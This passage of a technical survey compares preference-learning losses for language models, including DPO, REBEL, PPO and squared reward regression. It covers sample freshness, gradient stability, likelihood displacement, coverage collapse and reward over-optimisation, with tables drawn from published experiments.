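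Gao and colleagues found a small benefit in a similar test. They took the best and worst of five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as scored by ArmoRM, and trained on them with either DPO or one round of REBEL. REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO. The uncorrected win rates were 41.8% and 41.6%, and the Arena Hard scores were 34.5% and 34.0%. Matrenok and colleagues used the same reward model but mostly other models' responses, and in their experiments one round of REBEL at best matched DPO. Using score gaps on fixed data therefore appears to have a small effect, which can be positive or negative.

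### Changing where the responses come from

Fresh responses made a larger difference. With the true judge available throughout training, Sun and colleagues raised the 8B model's win rate from about 70% to 79% with the logistic loss, and from about 60% to 78% with the squared loss. The two losses then performed almost equally at 8B, but still differed by 7 points at 70B.

The summarisation experiments of Gao and colleagues separate the two effects further. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. The other methods sampled summaries from the current policy and scored them with a reward model of the same size as the policy. One of these methods, iterative DPO, was REBEL with the DPO loss in place of its own, so it used the scores only to pick the better of two newly sampled summaries.

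| Method | Responses | Feedback | 1.4B (%) | 2.8B (%) | 6.9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | – | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | fixed pairs | human labels | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | fresh | which score is higher | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | fresh | scores | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | fresh | score gaps | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Switching from DPO to iterative DPO raised the win rate by 4.5 points for the smallest model and 9.4 for the middle one. Replacing the labels with score gaps, as REBEL does, added another 7.9 and 7.1 points. The first gain may not come entirely from fresh sampling, because iterative DPO also changes the prompts and replaces human labels with a reward model's. Switching to REBEL changes only the loss, so the second gain is the best evidence that the size of the score gaps matters.

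Score gaps probably help so much here and so little on fixed pairs because two random samples from the same policy are often about equally good. A label then turns a tiny, unreliable difference in score into a full-strength preference, whereas regression gives the pair a target near zero. In the tests on fixed pairs, one of the two responses was the best of several, so fewer pairs were this close.

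PPO also uses the size of the scores, and it also outperformed iterative DPO, so most of REBEL's advantage over DPO is not specific to regression. REBEL was about 3 points ahead of PPO for the two smaller models, with standard deviations of around 1.4 points across three seeds. For the largest model, Gao and colleagues took PPO's result from another paper, so the half-point difference means little.

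With the 2.8B model, DPO's summaries scored nearly as high on average as REBEL's under the reward model (2.40 compared with 2.44), but GPT-4 preferred REBEL's far more often. DPO also moved the model more than twice as far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 64 compared with 29 for REBEL.

### How good the learned scores have to be

In practice, nobody can query the true judge during training, so Sun and colleagues also fitted a new reward model to the 120,000 pairs and used its scores to train the policy on fresh responses. The win rate was 57.3% at 8B and 52.9% at 70B, compared with 70.5% and 81.7% for DPO on the same pairs. According to the information objection, fitting a reward model can't add information to the preference data, and in this experiment it lost a great deal.

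Yet the reward models in the summarisation experiments were also learned from preference data, and the policies trained on them beat DPO easily. Two differences may explain the conflict. Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, so a reward model has less to learn than one that must judge answers to any question a chatbot might receive. DPO also had better data in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because its pairs came from the model it was training. The public summarisation dataset compares other models' summaries, which puts DPO at a disadvantage that fresh sampling removes. Sun and colleagues also didn't look for the best way to train a reward model, so their result shows only that a straightforward fit can fail.

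A developer can get much of the benefit of fresh responses without sampling continuously. Sun and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the 70B model, each time generating a new fixed dataset from the latest policy and judging it. The offline version improved with every round, and its gap to the online version shrank. After three rounds, the online version beat the starting model 93.8% of the time on the AlpacaEval prompts. Further rounds are less reliable with a learned reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with ArmoRM, a second round of REBEL raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 48.3% to 50.0% but lowered the Arena Hard score from 34.5% to 30.4%.

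Sun and colleagues recommend sampling from the current policy throughout training if the developer has a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. If the developer instead has a budget for human annotators, they recommend collecting new judgements of the latest policy's responses in each round and training on those offline, as Meta did for Llama 3.

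## Stability during training

Two losses with the same optimum can behave very differently during training. Training can go wrong in at least four ways. A few bad pairs can cause updates large enough to damage the policy. Good responses can lose probability while the loss falls. Samples from an older policy can push updates to the current one in the wrong direction. Progress can stall even though the policy gave better answers earlier. Reward regression helps with some of these problems more than others.

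### How hard each loss pushes

For a pair with margin $m$ and target $t$, the gradient of each loss with respect to the margin is

$$\text{DPO: } -\sigma(-m), \qquad \text{soft-label logistic: } \sigma(m) - \sigma(t), \qquad \text{squared: } m - t,$$

where the squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m-t)^2$. A negative gradient means that training raises the margin. For a target of 1, the values are:

| Margin | DPO | Soft-label logistic | Squared |
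|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.953 | −0.684 | −4 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.231 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.047 | +0.222 | +2 |

At a margin of 3, the soft-label and squared losses reduce the margin towards 1. DPO still increases it, though weakly, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

The gradient of the squared loss grows with the error, while the gradients of the logistic losses never exceed 1 in size, so a large reward-model error has more influence under the squared loss. Suppose the reward model gives a pair a target of 10 when the right value is 1. At a margin of 0, the squared loss has a gradient of −10, ten times that of a correct pair. The soft-label logistic loss has a gradient of about −0.5, roughly twice that of a correct pair. If the policy must give ten similar pairs the same margin, and one of them has the mistaken target, the margin settles at 1.9 under the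 squared loss and 1.14 under the soft-label logistic loss.

Most training programs cap the size of the whole batch's gradient, so one outlier rarely ruins a network, but it can still affect the direction of the update too much. Capping the reward gaps before training seems a better fix. The logistic loss has the opposite weakness, since it barely corrects a margin that overshoots a large target. With a target of 5 and a margin of 10, its gradient is 0.007, compared with 5 for the squared loss.

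The squared loss is also stable over a narrower range of learning rates. If each response has its own parameter, a step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the error $m - t$ by $1 - 2\alpha\beta^2$. At $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, this factor is −2, so an error of 1 becomes −2, 4 and −8 over three steps. With the same settings and a target of 1, the soft-label loss moves the margin from 0 to 0.69, 0.89 and 0.96.

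Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the initial gradients of the squared loss ten times as large, so a learning rate that worked with one reward model may fail with another. The logistic loss avoids this, but its soft labels approach 0 or 1 if the rewards are too large and carry almost no signal if they are too small. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, multiplied the score gaps from ArmoRM by 100 before turning them into soft labels, so a raw gap of 0.01 became a 73% preference.

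Fisch and colleagues gave DPO a finite ideal margin for each pair, as in IPO, without using a squared loss. They added a KL penalty, and the resulting loss rises less steeply than IPO's away from the ideal margin. When the data contain two linked preferences (A over B and B over C), adding the implied third (A over C) shifts IPO's solution but had no visible effect on this penalised version of DPO.

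### Why preferred responses lose probability

When NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 with DPO, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell. Fisch and colleagues show how this can happen in a bag-of-words model, a very simple policy that picks each word independently of the others. Each word has one parameter, so making a word more likely in one response makes it more likely in every response.

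Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and DPO trains it on one judgement, that "the film was great" is better than "the film was awful". The three shared words cancel in the gradient, so each step raises the parameter for "great", lowers the parameter for "awful" by the same amount, and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Change in each parameter | Log-ratio gap | "the film was great" | "the film was awful" | "great great great great" |
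|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.00007 | 0.0000002 | 0.568 |

The preferred sentence's probability rises slightly at first and then falls to nearly zero, even though the DPO loss decreases throughout. This happens because "great" takes probability from the other three words in the sentence.

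Fisch and colleagues prove that, in this model, DPO shifts probability from the preferred response towards one that repeats the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, because the policy may degenerate on similar pairs before it has learned much from the others. Razin and colleagues (2024) reported related findings under the name *likelihood displacement*.

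A real language model predicts each word from the words before it. The film sentences differ only in their last word, so DPO would raise the probability of "great" after "the film was", and the preferred sentence would become more likely unless shared weights interfered. The bag-of-words model exaggerates the problem, but real networks also share weights across responses, so an update meant for one response changes the probabilities of others.

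Pairwise regression can also make the preferred response less likely. For two responses with a positive target, its gradient starts in the same direction as DPO's, and the methods differ only in where training stops. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, regression stops when each parameter has moved by 0.5, and the probability of the preferred sentence has risen from 0.0016 to 0.0022. With $\beta = 0.1$, it stops when each parameter has moved by 5, and that probability has fallen to about 0.0000003. This can happen because the loss fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities.

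Regression helps when two responses have nearly equal rewards. If the reward gap were 0.1 instead of 1, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would stop at 0.5, before any damage. Similar responses often have similar scores, so regression tends to push less on the pairs for which displacement is worst. To directly keep the preferred response's probability from falling, a developer needs a target for each response, as in QRPO, or an extra supervised loss like NVIDIA's.

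Some loss of probability for preferred responses may be harmless. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the probabilities of two responses once it is large enough. They tried six settings of each method and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other chatbots on 433 prompts. The policies that gave preferred responses the highest probability were often not the best ones. A curve fitted the relation between this probability and the win rate about 25% better than a straight line. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps between preferred and rejected responses were associated with falling win rates after 1,000 steps.

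Shi, Land and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower probability of the preferred responses allows more varied answers, which helps on new prompts. They propose two signs that the probability has fallen too far. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them), especially after a rise. This can mean that other tokens have become more likely than those in the preferred responses. The other is a fall in the total probability of the most likely tokens, which makes the output more random and can lead the model to switch languages mid-answer. Developers can track both during training with little extra computation, and they seem more useful than the margin.

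### Training on stale samples

Even training on fresh responses usually involves some stale data. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that developers generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when they run the same model. Developers also split each batch into several updates, so the later updates use responses from an earlier version of the policy.

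PPO corrects for this with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and it clips this ratio to try to keep the policy close to the one that generated the data. Qi and colleagues argue that clipping often restrains the wrong updates. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 multiplies it by 100, so PPO clips the update, although it moves only 0.1% of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total probability, but PPO doesn't clip the update because the ratio is 0.81, within the common range of 0.8 to 1.2.

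Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) replaces PPO's clipping rule with a limit on an estimate of how much the distribution over next tokens has changed. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Some of PPO's instability therefore comes from its clipping rule, and a developer can fix that without switching to regression.

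A squared loss doesn't need the ratio of new to old probability as a weight. With an exact baseline, a response's target depends on its reward and the reference policy, whichever policy produced the response. The loss also uses the logarithm of probabilities, which makes it less sensitive to mismatches between programs. Suppose that two programs disagree by 1% on every token of a 1,000-token response, always in the same direction. The ratio for the whole response is then wrong by a factor of about 21,000. In the squared loss, the same disagreement shifts the implicit reward by 1.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 0.01 at $\beta = 0.001$. (PPO avoids the huge factor by using a separate ratio for each token, but its objective is then only an approximation that holds for small changes.)

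OAPL, by Ritter and colleagues (2026), uses a loss of this kind. Huang and colleagues describe it as Moonshot's loss with $A^*$-PO's estimate of the optimal value in place of the mean reward. The reference and the baseline both come from the policy $\pi_t$ that generated the responses, so the policy being trained can move away from $\pi_t$ without making the targets wrong. In principle, a developer can therefore keep training on a batch long after PPO's ratios would have become unreliable.

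A correct target is not enough if the old samples contain few of the responses that the new policy favours. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the accuracy required of a squared loss depends on a factor of $e^{S/\beta}$, where $S$ is the largest error on any response. With $S = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. A larger $\beta$ reduces this factor.

In practice, reward regression does work less well with old samples. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, either with several passes over old data or with new responses in each round. Before this training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

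| Method | Passes or rounds | Old responses (%) | New responses each round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Soft-label logistic regression | 3 | 36.5 | 44.0 |
| REBEL | 5 | 33.9 | 42.9 |

Both regression methods lost more than DPO did, but stale samples may not be the only cause. On-policy REBEL had already reached 40.8% after its first round, when its samples also came from the starting model, so the repeated passes or differences in settings may explain much of its gap. In a more closely controlled test on summarisation, Kim and colleagues trained a model with DPO for five passes on the data from the first on-policy round. The model stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while on-policy DPO made large gains.

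### When the best response becomes rarer

Even with fresh samples and exact gradients, training can also stall. REINFORCE scales each response's update by its current probability and its advantage. A fairly good response that the policy produces often can therefore gain probability faster than a better one it produces rarely.

Suppose a policy gives a good response (reward 0.9) 80% of the time, the best response (reward 1) 10% of the time and a bad response (reward 0) 10% of the time. If each response has its own parameter, one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward from 0.820 to 0.831 but lowers the probability of the best response from 0.100 to 0.097.

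The probability of the best response eventually recovers in this small case, but Huang and colleagues prove that the decline can be far worse. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. In their example, which has a single prompt, the starting policy gives a best response at least one time in six. The average reward rises throughout the first phase of training, but the probability of a best response shrinks until it is exponentially small in $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is how far below the maximum reward the developer will accept. The gradient almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

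They call this *coverage collapse*. Drawing a handful of responses from the starting policy and keeping the best would have solved the same problem.

The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. To come within $\epsilon$ of the highest reward, the policy has to move far from its starting point, which requires a $\beta$ of about $\epsilon$ or less. A penalty this weak has little effect until the best response is already extremely rare. The proof concerns one constructed problem, so it doesn't show how common coverage collapse is in language models. Huang and colleagues expect it to occur there too, because their example is so simple.

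### Resetting the reference

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose making the latest policy the new reference at regular intervals, as REBEL does after every round. The penalty can then be strong, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset. In the example with three responses, one exact round with $\beta = 1$ would raise the probability of the best response from 0.100 to 0.116. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ always favours the response with the highest reward, however rare it is.

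The first gradient step of on-policy regression is a policy-gradient step, so it would also lower the probability of the best response. Only later steps towards the same targets raise that probability above its starting value. The theory of Huang and colleagues therefore suggests solving each round's regression more accurately than the usual one to four steps per batch allow.

Their general theorem covers any method that resets the reference and solves each round well enough. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the highest reward is at most

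$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T},$$

where $C$ is the coverage of the starting policy. With $C = 6$, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1$, a shortfall of 0.01 takes 249 rounds. On at least 80% of prompts, the policy also stays at least half as likely as the starting policy to give a best response.

"Well enough" is very demanding, however. In this example, the theorem requires the KL divergence from each round's exact solution to be below about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. This accuracy is sufficient, but much lower accuracy may work in practice.

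Huang and colleagues then derive bounds for particular algorithms. The table shows how fast these bounds grow as the acceptable shortfall $\epsilon$ shrinks, omitting logarithms and other factors.

| Method, with reference resets | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty, no clipping | $1/\epsilon^3$ | $1/\epsilon^3$ |
| PPO with a KL penalty and clipping | no general bound | $1/\epsilon^3$ |
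| Squared loss, mean reward as baseline | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ |
| Squared loss, baseline estimated as in OAPL | $1/\epsilon^3$ | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Squared loss on pairs (on-policy REBEL) | $1/\epsilon^3$ | $1/\epsilon^3$ |

Reducing the shortfall tenfold multiplies the bound by 1,000 if it scales as $1/\epsilon^3$, by about 3,200 if it scales as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, and by 10,000 if it scales as $1/\epsilon^4$. The mean baseline has worse bounds than REBEL because it needs a larger $\beta$, and the OAPL baseline needs more samples because it uses more responses per prompt.

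Except for the row with clipping, these bounds assume that the network's features stay frozen, that training adjusts only one weight per feature, and that the reward is an exact linear function of the same features. The clipping result applies to more general policies, but it assumes that the optimiser nearly solves each round and that the policy can represent the exact solution. All the results treat a response as a single unit, whereas real policies generate it token by token.

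These results do not show that squared losses are better than regularised PPO. Unclipped PPO and on-policy REBEL have the same dependence on $\epsilon$, and two of the squared losses have a worse one. However, REBEL's loss in this model is a quadratic with no poor local minima, while PPO's objective is well behaved only near the reference. REBEL's sample bound also barely depends on the number of features, while the bound for unclipped PPO is proportional to it.

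The assumption about rewards probably favours regression, though. Kim and colleagues note that in a linear setting like this, regression on enough scored samples recovers the optimal policy exactly, without any rounds. The bounds are also all upper bounds, so a method with a worse bound could still be faster in practice.

According to the analysis, PPO's penalty keeps the optimisation manageable, while its clipping rule limits how many samples a developer needs when a few probability ratios become very large. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the two together, with a tighter clipping band for a stronger penalty. If $\beta$ equals the largest reward, their band for the probability ratio of a whole response runs from 0.14 to 7.4.

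### Fresh samples with a fixed reference

Kim and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about methods that never reset the reference. They study on-policy DPO, which samples new pairs from the latest policy in every round but keeps the starting model as the reference. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the policy somewhat closer to $\pi^*$. Responses sampled from this policy then provide more information about $\pi^*$ than the first batch did, so the next round makes a larger correction. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the batch size limits further improvement.

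The number of pairs needed for an error of $\epsilon$ with a fixed dataset from the starting policy grows like $C/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, where $C$ now measures how poorly the starting policy covers the responses that $\pi^*$ favours. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ pairs, where $R$ is the limit on how far the policy's parameters can move. For $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives 10 billion pairs offline and about 7 million on-policy, ignoring constants and some logarithms.

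This seems to contradict the warning by Huang and colleagues that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse, because the two papers have different goals. Kim and colleagues aim for the $\pi^*$ of a given $\beta$, whereas Huang and colleagues aim for the highest possible reward, which a fixed reference allows only if $\beta$ is tiny. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, a tiny $\beta$ would push $\pi^*$ far from the starting policy, and the first batch might have to be exponentially large. They assume that each round minimises the DPO loss exactly, so a vanishing gradient can't slow training in their analysis. Their other assumptions include linear policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

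On-policy regression on score gaps avoids the noise of preference labels. Kim and colleagues show that its error falls in proportion to $1/n$ for batches of size $n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for on-policy DPO. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many. The faster rate holds only if the policy can represent the reward model's scores exactly, and the error never falls below that of the reward model.

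The difference in goals also explains why Kim and colleagues call REBEL's resets a flaw. Enough rounds take the policy past $\pi^*$, until it always gives the highest-scoring response. If a program checks the answers, this may be what the developer wants. With a learned reward model, it is riskier.Subtracting a multiple of $\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ from the reward, as Gao and colleagues also propose, keeps some pull towards the starting model. Kim and colleagues compared a version that subtracts a small multiple with ordinary REBEL over five rounds, using the same chat data as before:

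| Round | REBEL (%) | REBEL with the subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |

REBEL peaked in the third round, as Kim and colleagues had predicted, while the modified version kept improving. REBEL's later decline was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts. Its $\beta$ also rose from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ over the first three rounds and then stayed there, so its later steps were much smaller than its first ones.

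## Over-optimisation of the reward

The small decline in REBEL's later rounds could be chance, but it resembles a problem that developers worry about, *over-optimisation*. A policy trained on a learned reward usually improves at first, but past some point its reward keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

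### Gold and proxy rewards

Tracing the decline with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. They defined true quality as the score given by InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

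They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, the first peaking at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The formulas were found by trial and error rather than derived from a theory, but the one for best-of-$n$, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

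Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect was like stopping training early, with $\beta$ determining how far the policy moved along the curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

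"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also advises against using KL divergence to compare methods. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, and a policy can increase its KL divergence by changing in ways unrelated to reward.

### Perfect regression on a flawed reward

Two things can cause over-optimisation. The reward model may overrate some bad responses, which training then makes common. Or the loss may keep changing the policy to fit a finite set of labels after the policy has learned everything useful from them, as DPO's loss does when each pair has only one label.

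A finite regression target stops the second process, because training no longer widens the margin once it equals the reward gap. However, the reward model has the same problem when it is fitted with one label per pair, since its ideal scores are also infinite. They stay finite only because developers stop its training early or regularise it. Regression therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, but it has the advantage of moving it to a model that developers can check and stop training separately from the policy.

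Regression does not address the first cause, because its exact optimum is the same $\pi^*$ as in reinforcement learning, and the formula for $\pi^*$ includes the learned reward and its errors.

To see this in the toy case, add a fourth response, D, which is gibberish. The reference policy produces it once in a thousand times (taken from A's share). Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 4. The scores of A, B and C are correct. These are the exact optimal policies:

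| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0 | 0.001 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.014 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| 1/2 | 1.02 | 0.128 | 2.08 | 1.57 |
| 1/3 | 3.53 | 0.554 | 3.07 | 0.86 |
| 1/4 | 6.05 | 0.906 | 3.81 | 0.19 |

The regression loss is zero for each of these policies at its own $\beta$, including the last, which answers with gibberish nine times out of ten. Since $T$ perfect rounds of REBEL have the same effect as one round at $\beta/T$, the rows also describe four rounds of REBEL with $\beta = 1$, where true quality peaks in the second round.

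Not every kind of error in the proxy makes the true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. If the two have the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. It falls only if the error is worse, such as when a rare response gets a score that is far too high.

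Regression on a fixed set of pairs is less exposed to such errors than the table suggests. D would almost never appear in the dataset, so the loss would not train the policy to produce it. Sampling from the current policy brought large gains in the comparisons above, but sooner or later it yields responses like D, which the reward model scores too highly, and the regression target then rewards them.

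Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come close to testing perfect regression directly. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Besides best-of-$n$, they computed $\pi^*$ itself by taking 8,192 responses to each test prompt and reweighting them by the exponential of the proxy reward. This involves no gradient steps, so it avoids any errors from training the policy. Even so, the best true reward they could reach grew very slowly with the proxy's training data, roughly as the square root of $\log M$ for $M$ comparisons.

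Their theory explains why. In a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, a further move away from the reference policy has no data to support it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by only about 0.7. A developer with twice as much data should therefore let the policy move only slightly further.

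The exact form of the curve is less certain than the fact that it changes slowly. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best-of-$n$ peaks, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for that proxy. All the labels came from a reward model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

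### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces the same kind of curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$. They trained each combination of model and loss for one pass over the data at each of seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during training and at the end.

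For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately, while the larger models began to get worse later. Runs with a weak penalty typically peaked after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.

That timing is hard to explain by overfitting alone, because no pair had appeared twice by then. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues instead emphasise that the losses leave the probabilities of unseen responses undetermined. They trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences, and with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC it ended up giving substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Because responses share the same weights, training can therefore make a policy worse long before the margins become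 very large.

IPO's fixed target did help. At the same $\beta$, IPO moved the policy less than the other two losses and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC performed much like DPO, although its loss also stops rewarding a wider margin at a finite point. In the versions used here, that point is a margin of 1 for both IPO and SLiC, but only IPO penalises margins above it. This suggests that penalising an excessive margin matters more than merely ceasing to reward a wider one. That would favour squared reward regression too, but the evidence is indirect because IPO's target is the same for every pair.

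Training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline, because within each model size neither the loss nor how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A developer therefore has to evaluate actual outputs during training, using a different judge from the one that supplied the training signal.

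Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also fitted the PPO formula from the gold-and-proxy experiments to their win rates. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the formula's fit is little evidence that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

The declines that Shi, Land and colleagues later saw in larger models fit this pattern. They also found that a higher likelihood of preferred responses was associated with better recall of facts, so the best point to stop training can depend on which ability one measures.

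Comparing DPO and regression at equal KL divergence takes more than one pair of runs. For example, in the summarisation experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL beat DPO with less than half the KL divergence, but DPO might have done better with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop. A fair test would trace the whole curve of quality against KL divergence for each loss on the same data. The warning about comparing methods by KL divergence would still apply, so the height of each curve's peak is probably more informative than the KL divergence at which it occurs.

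### A length bias in the preference data

Fisch and colleagues found a clear advantage for distillation over DPO in an experiment that compared tuned versions of each method, which is close to comparing their peak performance. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and relabelled every pair with it. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points.

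All the labels agreed with the oracle, so the bias came only from the choice of pairs. It could teach a model to prefer short or long summaries for their length alone. The policies were small PaLM 2 models. Fisch and colleagues searched for the best $\beta$ for each method and measured the average oracle reward of that method's summaries.

When the longer summary won at most half the time in the training data, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. These cases are harder because the training data lean towards short summaries while the oracle leans towards long ones. Plain distillation from a single reward model was the best method when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

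Plain distillation used a reward model fitted to the same skewed pairs that DPO trained on, so it had no extra information about length. Its finite targets may have limited how much of the bias the policy learned, or the explicit reward model may have generalised better than DPO's implicit one. The experiment can't separate these explanations. IPO also has a finite target and still did worse, which suggests that a finite target alone isn't enough and that the target should reflect how much better one response is than the other.

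A simulated oracle makes the results easy to measure but limits what can be concluded from them. The human annotators preferred longer summaries and the oracle also scores them higher, so a method that drifts towards longer summaries gains on this measure whether or not they serve readers better. Fisch and colleagues started all their reward models, apparently including the oracle, from the same small PaLM 2 model. If so, a learned reward model may make some of the same errors as the oracle, and a policy that exploits those errors would seem to improve. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold model was at least larger than every proxy.

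### Training for the worst case

If nobody knows which reward model is right, one can train the policy to do well under all the plausible ones. Fisch and colleagues call this approach *pessimistic*. For a set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

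Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes each reward model's arbitrary constant. Without this step, a reward model that gave low scores to everything would always count as the worst case.

With a single reward model, the maximum of this expression is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$, which is 0.229 in the original toy case. If a reward model allows a large improvement, its optimal policy is therefore far from the reference. Fisch and colleagues use this relation to turn the worst-case problem into a search among the optimal policies of the plausible reward models for the one closest to the reference.

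This rule is exact if the set contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail with a few separate models. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The reference policy has the best worst case. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for each reward model gives that model's higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and it scores lower than the reference under the other model. The rule would still choose one of these two optimal policies.

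In training, Fisch and colleagues approximate the search with the loss

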